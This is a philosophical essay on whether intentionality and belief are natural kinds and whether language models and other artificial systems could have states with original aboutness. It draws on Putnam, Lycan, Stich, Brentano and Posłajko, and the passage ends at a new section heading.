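# Intentionality as a natural kind, and whether living and artificial systems could share it

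## The question and the ideas it rests on

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thought about Paris has it, and so do the word "Paris" and a film about the city, but Paris itself is not about anything. Medieval philosophers coined the term from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at. Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century, proposing that all mental phenomena have this directedness and no physical phenomena do. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) noted in *Intentionality* that there was little agreement on how to analyze the property properly, and the disagreement has lasted.

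Suppose someone asks Marie where Paris is, and she writes "Paris is in France". Someone else asks a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text, and it prints the same sentence. Marie wrote hers because she has a belief about Paris. Some pattern of activity inside the program also led it to print that sentence rather than "Paris is in Peru". Is that pattern about Paris in the same sense as Marie's belief? The question concerns the inner states that produced the sentences, so the sentences themselves can't settle it, since both are true and tell a reader the same thing.

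Recent writers disagree about intentionality in AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory of observations and goals. It concludes that a wide range of existing accounts of belief imply that these agents can have beliefs, because the memory holds English sentences that are true or false and that help cause what the agent does next. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) allows that a system whose algorithm only minimises a numerical error might acquire, as a by-product, internal states that play the role of beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people ascribe to them.

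One natural way to argue about this is to pick a theory of belief and check whether the machine fits it. Another is to treat belief roughly as people treated water before chemistry, when everyone could point to examples but nobody knew what they had in common. William Lycan suggested that "belief" points toward a kind that only a mature psychology will identify. If so, whether the program has thoughts about Paris depends partly on something nobody has discovered yet.

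### Content, error and borrowed meaning

Intentionality is the property of being about something, and intentions are only one example of states that have it. Intending to visit Paris is about Paris, and so is remembering the city or wrongly believing that it lies in Belgium.

A state's content is what it is about or what it represents. Marie's belief has the content *that Paris is in France*, and the belief is true because of this content and the geography of Europe. Content alone does not make a state a belief, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* retells Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopper who carries a list and a detective who follows, listing what the shopper puts in the bag. The two lists may match word for word, but if the bag doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has made a mistake in shopping, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's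 list, the list is wrong. Desires are like the shopper's list, and beliefs are like the detective's. So someone who found content inside a program would still have to ask what kind of state had that content.

A state with content can also get things wrong, which philosophers call misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a person who glimpses some crumpled paper blowing along the street and sees it as a cat. The target of the person's brain state on this occasion is the paper, its content is *cat*, and the error is the mismatch between the two. Many philosophers regard the capacity for this sort of error as essential to representation. If a state were automatically about whatever caused it, its content would include the paper, and the person could never be mistaken. Smoke is a sign of fire in this weaker way, which leaves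 no room for error. When a language model prints "Paris is in Belgium", the sentence is plainly false, but it is much harder to tell whether a state inside the program was mistaken.

Thoughts can be about things that do not exist. People have believed in Poseidon, and their belief differed from a child's belief in Santa Claus, although neither figure exists. Ordinary relations do not work like this, since nobody can sit next to Poseidon. Dennett and Haugeland deny that the believers were thinking about their idea of Poseidon, which did exist. Anyone can accept that the idea exists without believing in the god, and a person who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one and still wants the diamond. They add that it matters how the thinker picks the object out. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, then whoever sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a woman may hope that Jones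 will marry her sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will. Both points are difficult for a theory that explains aboutness by a causal link from the thing to the thought, the first more obviously because Poseidon never caused anything.

The distinction that matters most for machines is between original and derived intentionality. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" have derived intentionality because they are about Napoleon by virtue of people who know of him using such marks to talk about him. Original intentionality does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* sets out the traditional view that minds have original intentionality, and that words, signposts and paintings get theirs from minds.

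Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the contrast with a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine enters an internal state they call Q. A good enough metal slug also produces Q, and that counts as an error. The same is true of a Panamanian quarter-balboa, a coin that American mints struck from the same stock as the US quarter and that a standard machine could not distinguish from one. If someone ships the machine to Panama and sells drinks with it there, accepting a balboa becomes correct and accepting a US quarter becomes an error, though nothing inside the machine has changed. The meaning of Q therefore depends on what the people around the machine want from it.

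An encyclopedia also has derived intentionality, and it would not obviously gain original intentionality if someone put its text into a computer that answered typed questions. A sceptic can describe a language model as a more elaborate version of that encyclopedia. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies the distinction to language models in a similar way, but its definition of intentionality requires more than representational structure. It defines intentionality as a relation between a subject and a meaningful object as presented to that subject. Under that definition, whether a language model has intentionality depends on whether it is a subject to which anything appears. The thinner definition, on which original aboutness is aboutness that no interpreter supplies, leaves open whether the model is such a subject, and an argument about kinds needs only this thinner definition.

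Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between original and derived intentionality. In his view, human intentionality is also derived, because it is a product of natural selection. He would therefore consider it a mistake to ask whether Marie has original intentionality while the program has only the derived kind.

### Three accounts of natural kinds

Gold is a natural kind and "footwear under $100" is not. The second grouping, an example from *Natural Kinds* (Brzović 2018), reflects a shopper's budget, and we learn almost nothing about a shoe from knowing it belongs there, except its price range. "Natural" describes the grouping and not the things in it, so elements that chemists have made in laboratories are still good candidates for natural kinds. Philosophers disagree about what makes a grouping natural, and how hard it would be for belief to qualify depends on the answer.

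Essentialism is the strictest account. It holds that all and only the members of a kind share an essence, which explains the other properties they have in common. The essence is usually an intrinsic property, one that a thing has whatever its surroundings. For gold it is atomic number 79, the number of protons in the nucleus. An atom either has 79 protons or doesn't, so the boundary is sharp. If belief were a kind of this sort, all and only beliefs would share some hidden structure, which would explain why believers reason and act as they do. Many essentialists would look for that structure in microscopic physical detail, but nervous systems vary so much that it would be hard to find there. Brzović raises this difficulty for pain, which humans, squids and snakes may all feel despite having very different nervous systems. An essentialist who wanted to include all three would have to find something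 more abstract that they share, and might then doubt that it counted as an essence.

Biological species fit essentialism badly. Mutation and drift can remove almost any trait from a lineage, and a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Richard Boyd proposed that kinds like these are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. In a species, the cause might be common ancestry, interbreeding or a shared way of life. A member needs a fair number of the properties but no particular one.

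For belief, the cluster might include responding to evidence, combining with other beliefs in inference, and working with desires to produce action. A mechanism would also have to explain why these features occur together in people. A program could then be a borderline case, with only some of the features. It could also have most of them for the wrong reason, for instance because it had learned to reproduce what believers write, with no internal mechanism connecting them. Brzović notes that cluster accounts have trouble specifying how many features are enough.

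Muhammad Ali Khalidi's *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (2015) starts from induction. One predicate is projectible relative to another when we can legitimately infer the second from the first. For example, we can infer "is green" from "is an emerald", but not "is oval". Knowing that a sample is gold supports many such inferences, including that it will melt at 1337 K and have a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre at standard temperature and pressure, even if nobody has tested it. Knowing that something is dirt supports very few, since sand, oil and soot can all be dirt and have little in common except being unwanted where they are. Khalidi takes projectibility to be necessary for a natural-kind term, though perhaps not sufficient, and explains it by causation. Certain core properties cause further properties, which cause others. Even gold is more complicated than the textbook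 version, because its core includes a mass number as well as the atomic number, and only a few isotopes last long enough to show the rest of gold's properties.

On Khalidi's account, the core properties of a kind may be functional or relational, and its edges may be fuzzy. He also drops Boyd's requirement that a mechanism hold the cluster of properties in balance. In *Cognitive Kinds* (2023), he applies the theory to the mind. He counts artificially intelligent systems, synthetic chemicals and engineered organisms among the things that scientists study and that are no less real for being made by humans.

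For belief to be a natural kind on Khalidi's account, knowing that a state is a belief that Paris is in France should let us predict much more about it, such as what its owner will infer from it and how it will change with new evidence. These predictions should hold across many circumstances, and some common causal pattern should explain why they do. To test whether a program has beliefs of the same kind, we would check whether findings about human beliefs carry over to its states.

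*Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach* points out that the more lenient accounts of kinds, the weak and moderate ones, do not separate objective groupings from conventional ones, so showing that belief is a kind in either sense would not show that beliefs are real. Ruth Millikan raises a different objection in her *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (2014). She holds that a belief that it is raining, like a heart, is what it is because of its function, and that categories of function do not in general pick out natural kinds. She could accept that beliefs are real and explanatory and still deny that they form a natural kind.

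### The argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls some accounts of the mind "real nature theories". They start from the idea that people's everyday skill at telling what others believe does not make them experts on what a belief is, just as being able to recognise water does not make someone a chemist. Combined with the idea of a natural kind, this leads to an argument about machines.

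1. Words such as "belief" and "about" refer to whatever kind underlies the standard human cases.
2. One kind underlies those cases.
3. Membership in that kind does not require living tissue.
4. Some artificial system has states that belong to the kind.

Therefore that system has content in the sense in which people do.

Premise 1 is a claim about language. If it is true, people can be wrong in most of what they say about beliefs and still be talking about beliefs, just as people who thought water was an element were still talking about water. The premise also conflates "belief" and "about", which may differ in scope. "About" applies to desires and perceptions as well as beliefs, so a program might have states that are about Paris without believing anything.

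Future research may not support the claim that intentionality is a single kind, since research sometimes finds several kinds where everyday speech has one word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions memory as a possible example. Memory for events and memory for facts may each be a kind, while memory in general is not. If belief split in the same way, a program might have one of the resulting kinds of state and lack another, and the question "does it believe that Paris is in France?" would have no single answer.

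Premise 3 is logically redundant, because premise 4 could not be true of a computer with no living parts unless premise 3 were also true. It is still worth stating separately, because someone can reject it without examining any machine, based on a view about what human thought is. Someone can also accept it and think that nobody has yet built anything that qualifies. Premise 4 requires evidence about what goes on inside actual systems, since many different processes could produce the words "Paris is in France". In *Intentionality*, Allen (2001) recommended a similar division of labour, urging cognitive scientists to use philosophical theories of intentionality as starting points for empirical work.

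The conclusion implies that the system has the same property as Marie's belief, rather than one that depends on its users' interpretation. It does not imply that the system has feelings, unless feeling turns out to be part of the kind.

The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. If premises 1 and 2 are true, and science finds that some process of living tissue is part of what a belief is, as hydrogen is part of what water is, then no computer would have beliefs, however it behaved. Pyrite can look like gold without being gold, and a program might likewise discuss Paris for years without a mistake and have no thoughts about it. John Searle is the best-known defender of a similar view. Dennett and Haugeland noted that many thinkers feel sure no artifact could have our sort of intentionality, however convincing the illusion, and they called this a persuasive theme and "not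 really an argument". The natural-kind proposal could turn it into an argument, given the right biology. Given different findings, some clumsy machine that nobody would mistake for a thinker could turn out to have states of the right kind.

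## Can "belief" name a kind nobody has yet described?

According to premise 1 of the argument, "belief" and "about" refer to whatever kind underlies the standard human cases, even if nobody can yet say what that kind is. In the early 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how words like "gold", "tiger" and "water" could refer to kinds that speakers can't define, and Lycan extended the explanation to "belief".

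### How "water" refers

Many earlier philosophers held some version of a description theory, on which a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. "Gold" would then refer to whatever is a yellow metal of a certain sort. Kripke objected that the description can be wrong. If we found out that gold only looks yellow because of some trick of the light, we would conclude that gold isn't yellow, not that there is no gold. On Kripke's view, a description can still serve to introduce a word. In a passage that deRosset (2011) quotes in lecture notes, Kripke describes how someone introduces a word by pointing at a thing or describing it, and speakers then pass the word along a chain. Later speakers may never have heard the original description.

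Putnam's best-known argument is a science-fiction story, told first in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) and at greater length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like ours, where some people speak English. The liquid in its seas and taps tastes like water and quenches thirst, but instead of H2O it has a long formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, Oscar1 lived on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth, and they were alike in all their thoughts and feelings. Putnam concludes that Oscar1's word "water" nevertheless referred to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ. If so, what goes on in a speaker's head doesn't determine what the word refers to.

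Putnam explains the verdict by looking at how someone might teach the word. The teacher points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water". She assumes that the liquid in the glass is the same liquid as most of what she and other speakers have called "water" before. If she is right, then something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. What makes two samples the same liquid is a scientific question, and later work can overturn any answer to it. So an English speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, although nobody would have discovered the mistake for about fifty years. If the teacher has pointed to a glass of gin without noticing, her assumption is false and she wouldn't want anyone to accept her definition. Putnam says that "fallback" conditions then take over.

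Speakers can also rely on each other to fix what a word refers to. Putnam admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because others in his community can. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. "Water" had no such experts in 1750, and "belief" arguably has none now, or has several kinds of expert who disagree.

The same paper states the view in terms of possible worlds, the ways things might have been. There are two ways to understand what the teacher said:

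- For every world W, a thing in W is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff people point to *in W*.
- For every world W, a thing in W is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff we point to *in the actual world*.

On one reading, "water" has the same meaning everywhere but refers to different liquids in different worlds. Putnam defends the other reading, on which "water" is what Kripke called a rigid term and refers to the same liquid in every world. If "belief" works the same way, a state counts as a belief only if it is the same kind of state that actual people have when they believe something. Creatures who talked and acted just as we do because of a quite different kind of inner state would not have beliefs, though they might well have a word that sounded the same.

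Not everyone shares Putnam's intuition about Twin Earth, and one could say that XYZ is another form of water, as heavy water is. A defender of Putnam can answer that the water people drank on Earth always contained a little heavy water but never any XYZ. *Externalism without Essentialism* raises a deeper difficulty by arguing that Putnam's account of reference can't support his verdict about Twin Earth without Kripke's essentialism, which Putnam later tried to distance himself from. This matters for belief because Boyd's and Khalidi's accounts of kinds are not essentialist. If XYZ had most of the properties that cluster together in water, a cluster theorist might have to count it as water. So someone who thinks of a program's states as a sort of XYZ, outwardly similar to beliefs but different underneath, can't rely on Putnam's verdict without first defending a strict view of kinds. In *Is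 Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) had already said that science has to work out what distinguishes natural kinds, and that analysing meanings won't be enough.

### Lycan's proposal

Lycan applied this account to the mind in a 1988 book. Stephen Stich, in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* (1992), quotes him as writing that the ordinary word "belief" "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped". Lycan thought that only a mature psychology would reveal which kind it is. He was willing to reject large parts of the common-sense view of belief as mistaken without concluding that people had been talking about something else.

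Applied to belief, this would work roughly by starting with samples, such as Marie's belief that Paris is in France and other people's beliefs about other things. Common-sense descriptions of these states help people find samples, as "the clear stuff in lakes" helps them find water. Psychologists would then investigate what the samples have in common. Anything else of the same kind would also be a belief, wherever it occurs, and any part of the common-sense description that didn't fit would be a mistake.

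Lycan also predicted that "belief" would turn out to refer to some information-bearing inner state of a sentient being, which would seem to exclude any program that feels nothing. But this was a prediction about what science will find, not a condition on what the word refers to. If psychologists found that the kind also occurs in things without feelings, then by Lycan's own account of reference the word would still refer to that kind, and his prediction would be wrong. Stich's review of the book, *William G. Lycan, Judgement and Justification* (1993), reports that Lycan identified a conscious or active belief with a sentence-like representation that some part of the mind stores and plays back. This more detailed theory is also a guess about the nature of the kind, and "belief" could still refer to that kind if the theory were refuted.

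I think Lycan's examples hide a difference between belief and water, which is that we can't point to a sample of belief. We see Marie buy a ticket to Paris and hear her say where Paris is, and we suppose that something in her is responsible for both. In this respect, "belief" is more like a doctor's name for whatever is causing a set of symptoms. Such a name can be legitimate before anyone knows the cause, though it can also turn out that the symptoms have no common cause.

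### From the word to the thing

Lycan's proposal can look like a quick way to show that beliefs exist. Witold Hensel, in *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach to the Debate*, reconstructs the reasoning in four steps:

1. "Belief" is a natural-kind term, in everyday explanations of behaviour as well as in scientific ones.
2. People can hold a theory full of false generalisations about a natural kind, and even get its main features wrong, while their word for it still picks out the right things.
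3. Natural kinds are objective divisions in the causal structure of the world.
4. So "belief" probably refers to something, and beliefs are real.

The four steps are a reply to Paul Churchland's eliminativism. He had argued that everyday psychology is a theory, and a bad one, so science has no more reason to keep beliefs and desires than the posits of any other bad theory. The steps are supposed to show that this doesn't follow, since a bad theory may still be about something real.

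The first step is ambiguous, though. "Natural-kind term" might mean a word that refers to a natural kind. In that case, the first step already assumes that there is a kind for "belief" to refer to, which an eliminativist denies. Or it might mean a word that speakers intend to pick out whatever kind underlies their samples. "Belief" is plausibly a word of this sort, but the intention fails if the samples share no kind. The conclusion therefore needs the further premise that they do share one, which no theory of reference can establish.

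Eliminativists usually start from a list of properties that people ordinarily attribute to beliefs, argue that nothing in a future science will have most of them, and conclude that there are no beliefs. Stich, who had once argued in a similar way, came to see that these premises show only that scientists would disagree with common sense about the states in question, and people can disagree about the same thing. If every disagreement meant a change of subject, theorists could hardly ever disagree. To reach their conclusion from this disagreement, eliminativists need a theory of what the word "belief" refers to.

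If "belief" refers only to whatever fits the common-sense description exactly, a few small errors in common sense are enough to show that beliefs don't exist. Nobody ever thought common sense was right about everything, so eliminativism is trivially true. The same reasoning would show that nothing people now believe in exists, since scientists will probably improve every present theory in the next hundred years. If Lycan is right about reference, however, Stich finds it hard to see how anything could show that beliefs don't exist, because whatever science discovered, a believer in beliefs could say that we had been wrong about them. Eliminativism is then trivially false. Eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Stich asks why, on Lycan's theory, we shouldn't say that phlogiston exists, that it is what we call oxygen, and that those chemists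 were just wrong about a lot of things.

I think the best answer to this is Putnam's example of the glass of gin. He wrote it before Stich's work, not as a reply to it, but it shows that pointing at samples can fail. The teacher's definition works only if the stuff in front of her is the same kind of stuff as the rest of what people call "water". Phlogiston was in a worse position, because chemists had no sample of it to point to. They had fires and ash, and they supposed that something left the burning material. Oxygen enters the reaction from the air, so anyone who identifies phlogiston with oxygen has to give up the role by which chemists introduced the word, as well as various opinions about it. "Belief" could fail in the same way. Perhaps the states that lead Marie to say that Paris is in France, to buy her ticket and to correct a friend's map have nothing important in common, in which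 case there would be no kind for Lycan's dim pointing to pick out. So on his theory eliminativism is false if premise 2 is true, but it isn't trivially false.

The drawback of this answer is that it keeps part of the description fixed. A belief must at least be something that could underlie what people say and do, or else "belief" could refer to anything. We can't tell from the gin example how much of that role has to be kept.

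Stich at first looked for a theory of reference between the two extremes. He then decided that this was a mistake, because such theories are too easy to construct and it is unclear what would make one of them correct. One account might describe the everyday notion of reference, if there is only one, while others might describe related notions that are useful in psychology, linguistics or epistemology. Stich sees no reason to expect only one account to be correct, just as he and Robert Cummins expect no single notion of representation in cognitive science. If he is right, "there are no beliefs" isn't definitely true or false until someone says which notion of reference they have in mind. Similarly, "this program has beliefs" could be true on one notion and false on another, with no further fact to settle it.

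I think the best reply to Stich's doubts about reference is to stop using the word "belief" for a while. A chemist can find out whether the liquid on Twin Earth has the same composition as ours without any theory of what "water" means. In the same way, researchers can ask whether a state inside a program is of the same kind as the state that made Marie write "Paris is in France", and Stich's doubts don't affect that question. Finding such states doesn't establish that the program has beliefs, which is what most people who ask about machines want to know. But they would learn a great deal from finding out whether the program has these states, and it isn't obvious what they would still be missing.

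### What remains when the disputed properties go

Hensel's own complaint is about how the debate goes once philosophers accept Lycan's way of thinking. A realist describes beliefs and says they are real. A critic shows that probably nothing fits the description. Then a second realist says the critic has refuted only one conception of belief, not belief itself, since "belief" is a natural-kind term and beliefs never had to fit that description.

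Hensel's first example is the language of thought. Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language. William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if a certain type of neural network turned out to model the mind better, there might be no separate inner states of the kind beliefs were supposed to be. John Heil answered that beliefs need not be separate states, because Fodor's theory wasn't the only one available. The second example is consistency. Critics have argued that a belief should be a single representation that guides both what a person says and does, and that a person's beliefs should mostly fit together. They doubt that anything in the head meets both conditions. A realist can drop these conditions. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, so someone might store the belief that Marty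 loves cheesecake in one fragment and the belief that he hates it in another, and act on whichever the context brings up.

Each of these moves may be reasonable, but Hensel objects to their consequences. If a belief is any inner state that has propositional content (content that can be true or false) and causes things, the claim that beliefs are real is compatible with theories that overturn nearly all of our common-sense view of the mind. Churchland, the most famous opponent of realism about belief, himself accepts inner representations, so this thin definition would make him a firm realist. Hensel proposes to reconnect the concept with the generalisations in which people use it, such as those that link beliefs and desires to action, and to ask whether those generalisations are approximately true.

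The same complaint applies to machines. Suppose someone finds that a program constantly contradicts itself and that no single state guides both what it prints and what it does. If consistency and unity were never part of belief, this finding isn't evidence that the program lacks beliefs, but consistency wouldn't be evidence that it has them either.

Krzysztof Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, answers that we should hold on to the properties that made us interested in beliefs. For Posłajko, these are having propositional content and causing actions. A philosopher who gives up either can keep using the word, since "there are no semantic police", but few people will care whether the resulting "beliefs" exist. If no state has both properties, those who deny that beliefs exist are right. Posłajko does not side with Lycan, and thinks on present evidence that beliefs are not a natural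 kind. That makes the reply more useful, because it shows how a discovery could count against the existence of beliefs without every small error about them doing so.

I think this is roughly the right repair. Dropping a property isn't bad in itself. Chemists could legitimately stop thinking that water was an element because they could keep examining the same samples. We identify beliefs mostly by what they do, so we have less freedom to drop their properties. Premise 1 then becomes the more modest claim that "belief" refers to the kind that underlies the human samples, provided that states of that kind have content and help to cause what people do. This combines Putnam's theory with the description theory. Someone could object that it leaves out what they care about, such as whether believers feel anything, and Posłajko's rule doesn't specify whose interests count.

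### Which kind does a sample belong to?

Even a good sample belongs to many kinds. The stuff in Putnam's glass is water, but it is also a liquid, a solvent and a compound of hydrogen, and pointing at it doesn't settle which kind is meant. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the teacher has to point to the stuff *as* something. The word "liquid" narrows the options somewhat for Putnam's teacher, but "same state as Marie's" is much vaguer. Her belief about Paris is a state of a mammal's nervous system, a state that carries information, a memory, a state she can put into words, and something she can be conscious of.

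Hensel thinks the problem is serious if kinds cross-cut one another, as they seem to in biology and psychology. We can refer to a kind first and describe it later only if our word picks out a single kind. Otherwise a word like "belief" may refer to many overlapping kinds, and which of them scientists investigate may depend on accidents of research. ("Jade", which turned out to name two minerals, is a simpler case.) Posłajko likewise thinks there are many ways of making "belief" precise and none is objectively the best, but adds that the debate can go on, because realism would gain support if even one of them had the two core properties and supported real predictions.

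Suppose researchers find a state, S, in a program that sells train tickets. S forms when the program reads that Paris is in France, goes away when the program reads good evidence to the contrary, and affects which tickets and currency the program recommends. Suppose also that the program has no feelings or experiences.

Everyday beliefs can serve as the samples, such as Marie's belief about Paris and her neighbour's belief that the bakery is shut. Psychologists might find that these share a cluster of properties of the sort Boyd described: they change with the evidence, combine with other states in inference, and work with desires to produce action. S, a state of the ticket-selling program, also changes with the evidence and seems to combine with other states in inference. It has the third property only if the program's goal of selling tickets is enough like a desire. In that case S is a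 belief, and otherwise it is at best a borderline case.

Samples from vision science include states that represent texture gradients, such as the way the bricks in a long wall look smaller and closer together as they recede. They also include states in the dorsal stream, a visual pathway in the brain that guides movements such as reaching, largely without the person's awareness. Perhaps all these states track some feature of the surroundings, and the system uses them to control what it does. By that standard, the state a robot vacuum cleaner uses to track the nearest chair leg looks like an excellent candidate. S is less clear because the program has only ever processed text, so S may track what people write about Paris rather than Paris itself. The choice of samples can therefore affect what a state is about as well as whether it is about anything.

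Many people would say that such visual states are not samples of *belief*, though they may be samples of aboutness. But according to Stich's review, Lycan thought that parts of the perceptual system might have beliefs about texture gradients. Stich wondered what could give those beliefs their content. One of Lycan's suggestions was to compare a state's role in reasoning with that of an English sentence. But Stich's own thoughts about texture gradients connect with thoughts about depth perception, safe driving and getting to the theatre in New York, and nothing in the visual system reasons about the theatre. S might do better on this test than the visual states, since neighbouring states in the program presumably concern trains, borders and money.

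The third set of samples consists of conscious thoughts, such as Marie's thought of Paris as she looks out of the train window. If these thoughts are about Paris because of what it is like to have them, S would not qualify, even if it sold tickets well. But investigators might find that consciousness accompanies the thoughts without being what makes them about Paris. Similarly, every sample of water in 1750 came from Earth, but coming from Earth is not part of what water is.

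Someone could also combine all three sets. The more varied the samples, the less they are likely to share, and perhaps they would have in common only that each state carries information that some system uses. S and the vacuum cleaner would then both qualify. The program is the same in every case, so anyone who uses premise 1 to judge a machine has to say beforehand which human states are the samples and in what respect other states have to be like them. Everyday speech favours the first set for "belief", but I don't think it favours any set for "about".

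### Brentano's version

Uriah Kriegel, in *Brentano's Concept of Mind*, finds a similar model in Brentano, but there the kind term is "mind" or "mental". Inner perception fixes what the term refers to, and intentionality is the underlying nature of the mental, as H2O is of water. Brentano never set out such a theory of reference. Kriegel attributes it to him because it explains why Brentano used inner perception to introduce the subject of psychology and then called intentionality the best of the six marks of the mental he proposed.

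Brentano used "inner perception" to mean the awareness people have of their own experiences as they have them. An angry person attends to whatever caused the anger but is still aware of being angry. Introspection is different, since someone who turns to observe their rage has already calmed down a little. On Kriegel's reading, we first meet mental states through inner perception, then form the concept of a mental state as anything that shares their nature.

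Brentano thought that all six marks apply to exactly the same states, so there must be a further reason to think that intentionality is that nature. Kriegel explains the reason with an analogy to birds. All and only birds are feathered bipeds, but biologists don't distinguish species of bird by their feathers. DNA both sets birds apart from other animals and distinguishes one species from another, so it is a better candidate for what makes something a bird. Brentano divided mental states by the way they are directed at their objects. Judgements, including perceptions, present something as true. Emotions and desires present it as good or bad. A third class, which includes imagining an octopus smiling, does neither. For Brentano, then, intentionality both sets mental states apart from everything else and distinguishes one kind of mental state from another.

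The samples are all conscious, but Kriegel argues that there could also be unconscious mental states. These would have to resemble conscious ones in their underlying nature, and would then be just as mental. Brentano denied that unconscious mental states exist. Kriegel finds this denial the least convincing part of Brentano's view, and thinks a follower of Brentano could drop it and count states of the dorsal stream as mental because they sometimes misrepresent. By the same reasoning, if S had original intentionality, it would be a mental state in the full sense, even if nothing in the program were conscious.

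However, Kriegel's reading doesn't help anyone decide whether S has original intentionality. The argument about machines treats intentionality as something whose nature science has yet to find, whereas for Brentano intentionality is itself the nature that inquiry finds. Kriegel considers the objection that intentionality can't be a hidden nature like H2O, since inner perception makes us aware of it, and replies that only empirical study could show that it is the feature by which mental states divide. That may be true, but it means only that the importance of intentionality is discovered empirically. What intentionality consists in is a further question, which a follower of Brentano could approach as Lycan does.

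The two approaches also start from different samples. In most current philosophy of mind, Kriegel says, a state counts as mental if it plays the right part in explaining behaviour. He thinks Brentano's first-person starting point is much closer to how people ordinarily think of the mind. If he is right, and if the same holds for "about" as well as "mental", then we should compare S with Marie's thought as she looks out of the train window. What she does at the ticket counter would then be only indirect evidence.

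## Does belief meet the standards for a natural kind?

Pointing at samples of belief picks out a kind only if the samples all belong to the same kind, which is premise 2 of the argument. In his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Krzysztof Posłajko argues that they probably don't, and concludes that beliefs exist but are not "real" in a technical sense. Ten philosophers criticised the book, and he replied, in a 2025 special issue of the Polish philosophy journal *Studia Semiotyczne*, also titled *Unreal Beliefs*.

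### Existing without being real

The technical sense comes from David Lewis, who thought that properties are cheap. For any collection of things, however arbitrary, there is a property that exactly those things have, so Marie's left shoe, the Moon and all the buses in Peru share one. Only a few properties mark a genuine resemblance, as having a certain electric charge does. Lewis called these natural, and naturalness comes in degrees. Posłajko counts a property as real if it is reasonably natural, which means that it passes three tests:

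- The things that have it are objectively alike, and don't belong together merely by convention.
- It figures in causal explanations.
- More basic properties can explain it, even if they can't strictly define it.

The category "head of state" does poorly on these tests. Heads of state exist, but some have mostly ceremonial jobs while others rule almost as dictators, and nobody has found anything interesting that is true of them all. Posłajko thinks beliefs are like this. When we say that Marie believes Paris is in France, we may well be saying something true, but we aren't describing a type of mental state that scientists studying the mind would recognise.

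To show how little believers may have in common, Posłajko describes two people who both believe that John F. Kennedy went to Harvard. One is a scholar of American presidents, and the other is a distracted student who doesn't care about past politicians but happens to remember this fact. A mixture of what they tend to say and do, brain processes they are unaware of, and feelings may make it true that each of them believes it, but Posłajko sees no reason to expect a similar mixture in both. Amir Horowitz, one of the ten critics, replies that the two beliefs may differ in content, since the scholar's could include much more about Kennedy. If they do have the same content, they should lead to the same behaviour when combined with the same other beliefs and desires. Posłajko doubts that there is a principled place to stop distinguishing contents in this way. His own belief that Birmingham is north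 of Oxford might have changed its content when he visited the two cities, and again as he began to forget them, and if contents differ that finely, no two people ever share a belief.

Posłajko thinks belief isn't a natural kind on any of the usual accounts. On the strictest reading of Lewis, a natural kind must reduce to fundamental physics, and belief doesn't. Essentialism fits belief poorly, since a state seems to be a belief because of what it does, and states that do the same thing may have no hidden structure in common. Boyd's account requires a mechanism that keeps a kind's properties clustered together, and Posłajko doubts that the mechanisms in our heads work with anything like beliefs. Khalidi's account requires only projectibility, which Posłajko takes to require generalisations about beliefs that don't already follow from the meaning of the word, and he finds none. Psychologists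 don't agree on how to detect beliefs, and "belief" plays so many roles in their theories that it probably covers several kinds of state.

Horowitz suspects that these standards exclude anything defined by its function. Posłajko answers that predators are defined by what they do, yet they share many other features. The many types of valve, by contrast, share nothing of substance except being valves. Belief could have turned out to be like "predator", but on present evidence it looks to him more like "valve".

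The causal test is harder to apply, because something in Marie plainly makes her buy a ticket to Paris. Posłajko asks whether it does so because of its content. Putnam's two speakers from 1750, Oscar1 and Oscar2, can illustrate his argument. Their inner states are the same, although one thinks about H2O and the other about XYZ. If a neighbour convinces each of them that the stuff in the well is poisoned, both put down their glasses. The news changes what each man does by changing his inner state, without changing the past encounters that made his thoughts about one liquid rather than the other. So if changing a cause must change its effect, the inner state is the cause and its content is not. Posłajko thinks this holds for beliefs in general, because what a concept is about always depends partly on how the person acquired it.

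Horowitz accepts most of this but thinks it only leads to a choice of words. A hollow in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, but rain collects in it either way. We can say that footprints collect rain, or that hollows do and footprints as such don't, and no further fact decides the matter. Similarly, we can call Oscar1's inner state a belief that gets its content from outside, in which case beliefs cause actions, or we can refuse to call it a belief. This seems right about whether *beliefs* are causes. But it doesn't help anyone who hoped that content itself would explain behaviour, since the outside source of a state's content affects behaviour no more than a hollow's origin affects how much rain it holds.

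Posłajko thinks that every attempt to explain belief in more basic terms, by deriving its content from things like information or biological function, has run into serious problems. But money seems equally hard to derive from physics, as Tadeusz Zawidzki points out in Studia Semiotyczne, because what counts as a certain sum depends on what people believe and want. Economists still use the concept of money to make good predictions. So failing this test can hardly disqualify belief on its own, and Posłajko's case depends mostly on his claim that there are no surprising generalisations about belief. He grants that this is an empirical matter and that he could be wrong, but he thinks realists have the burden of proof and haven't met it.

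### When people say one thing and do another

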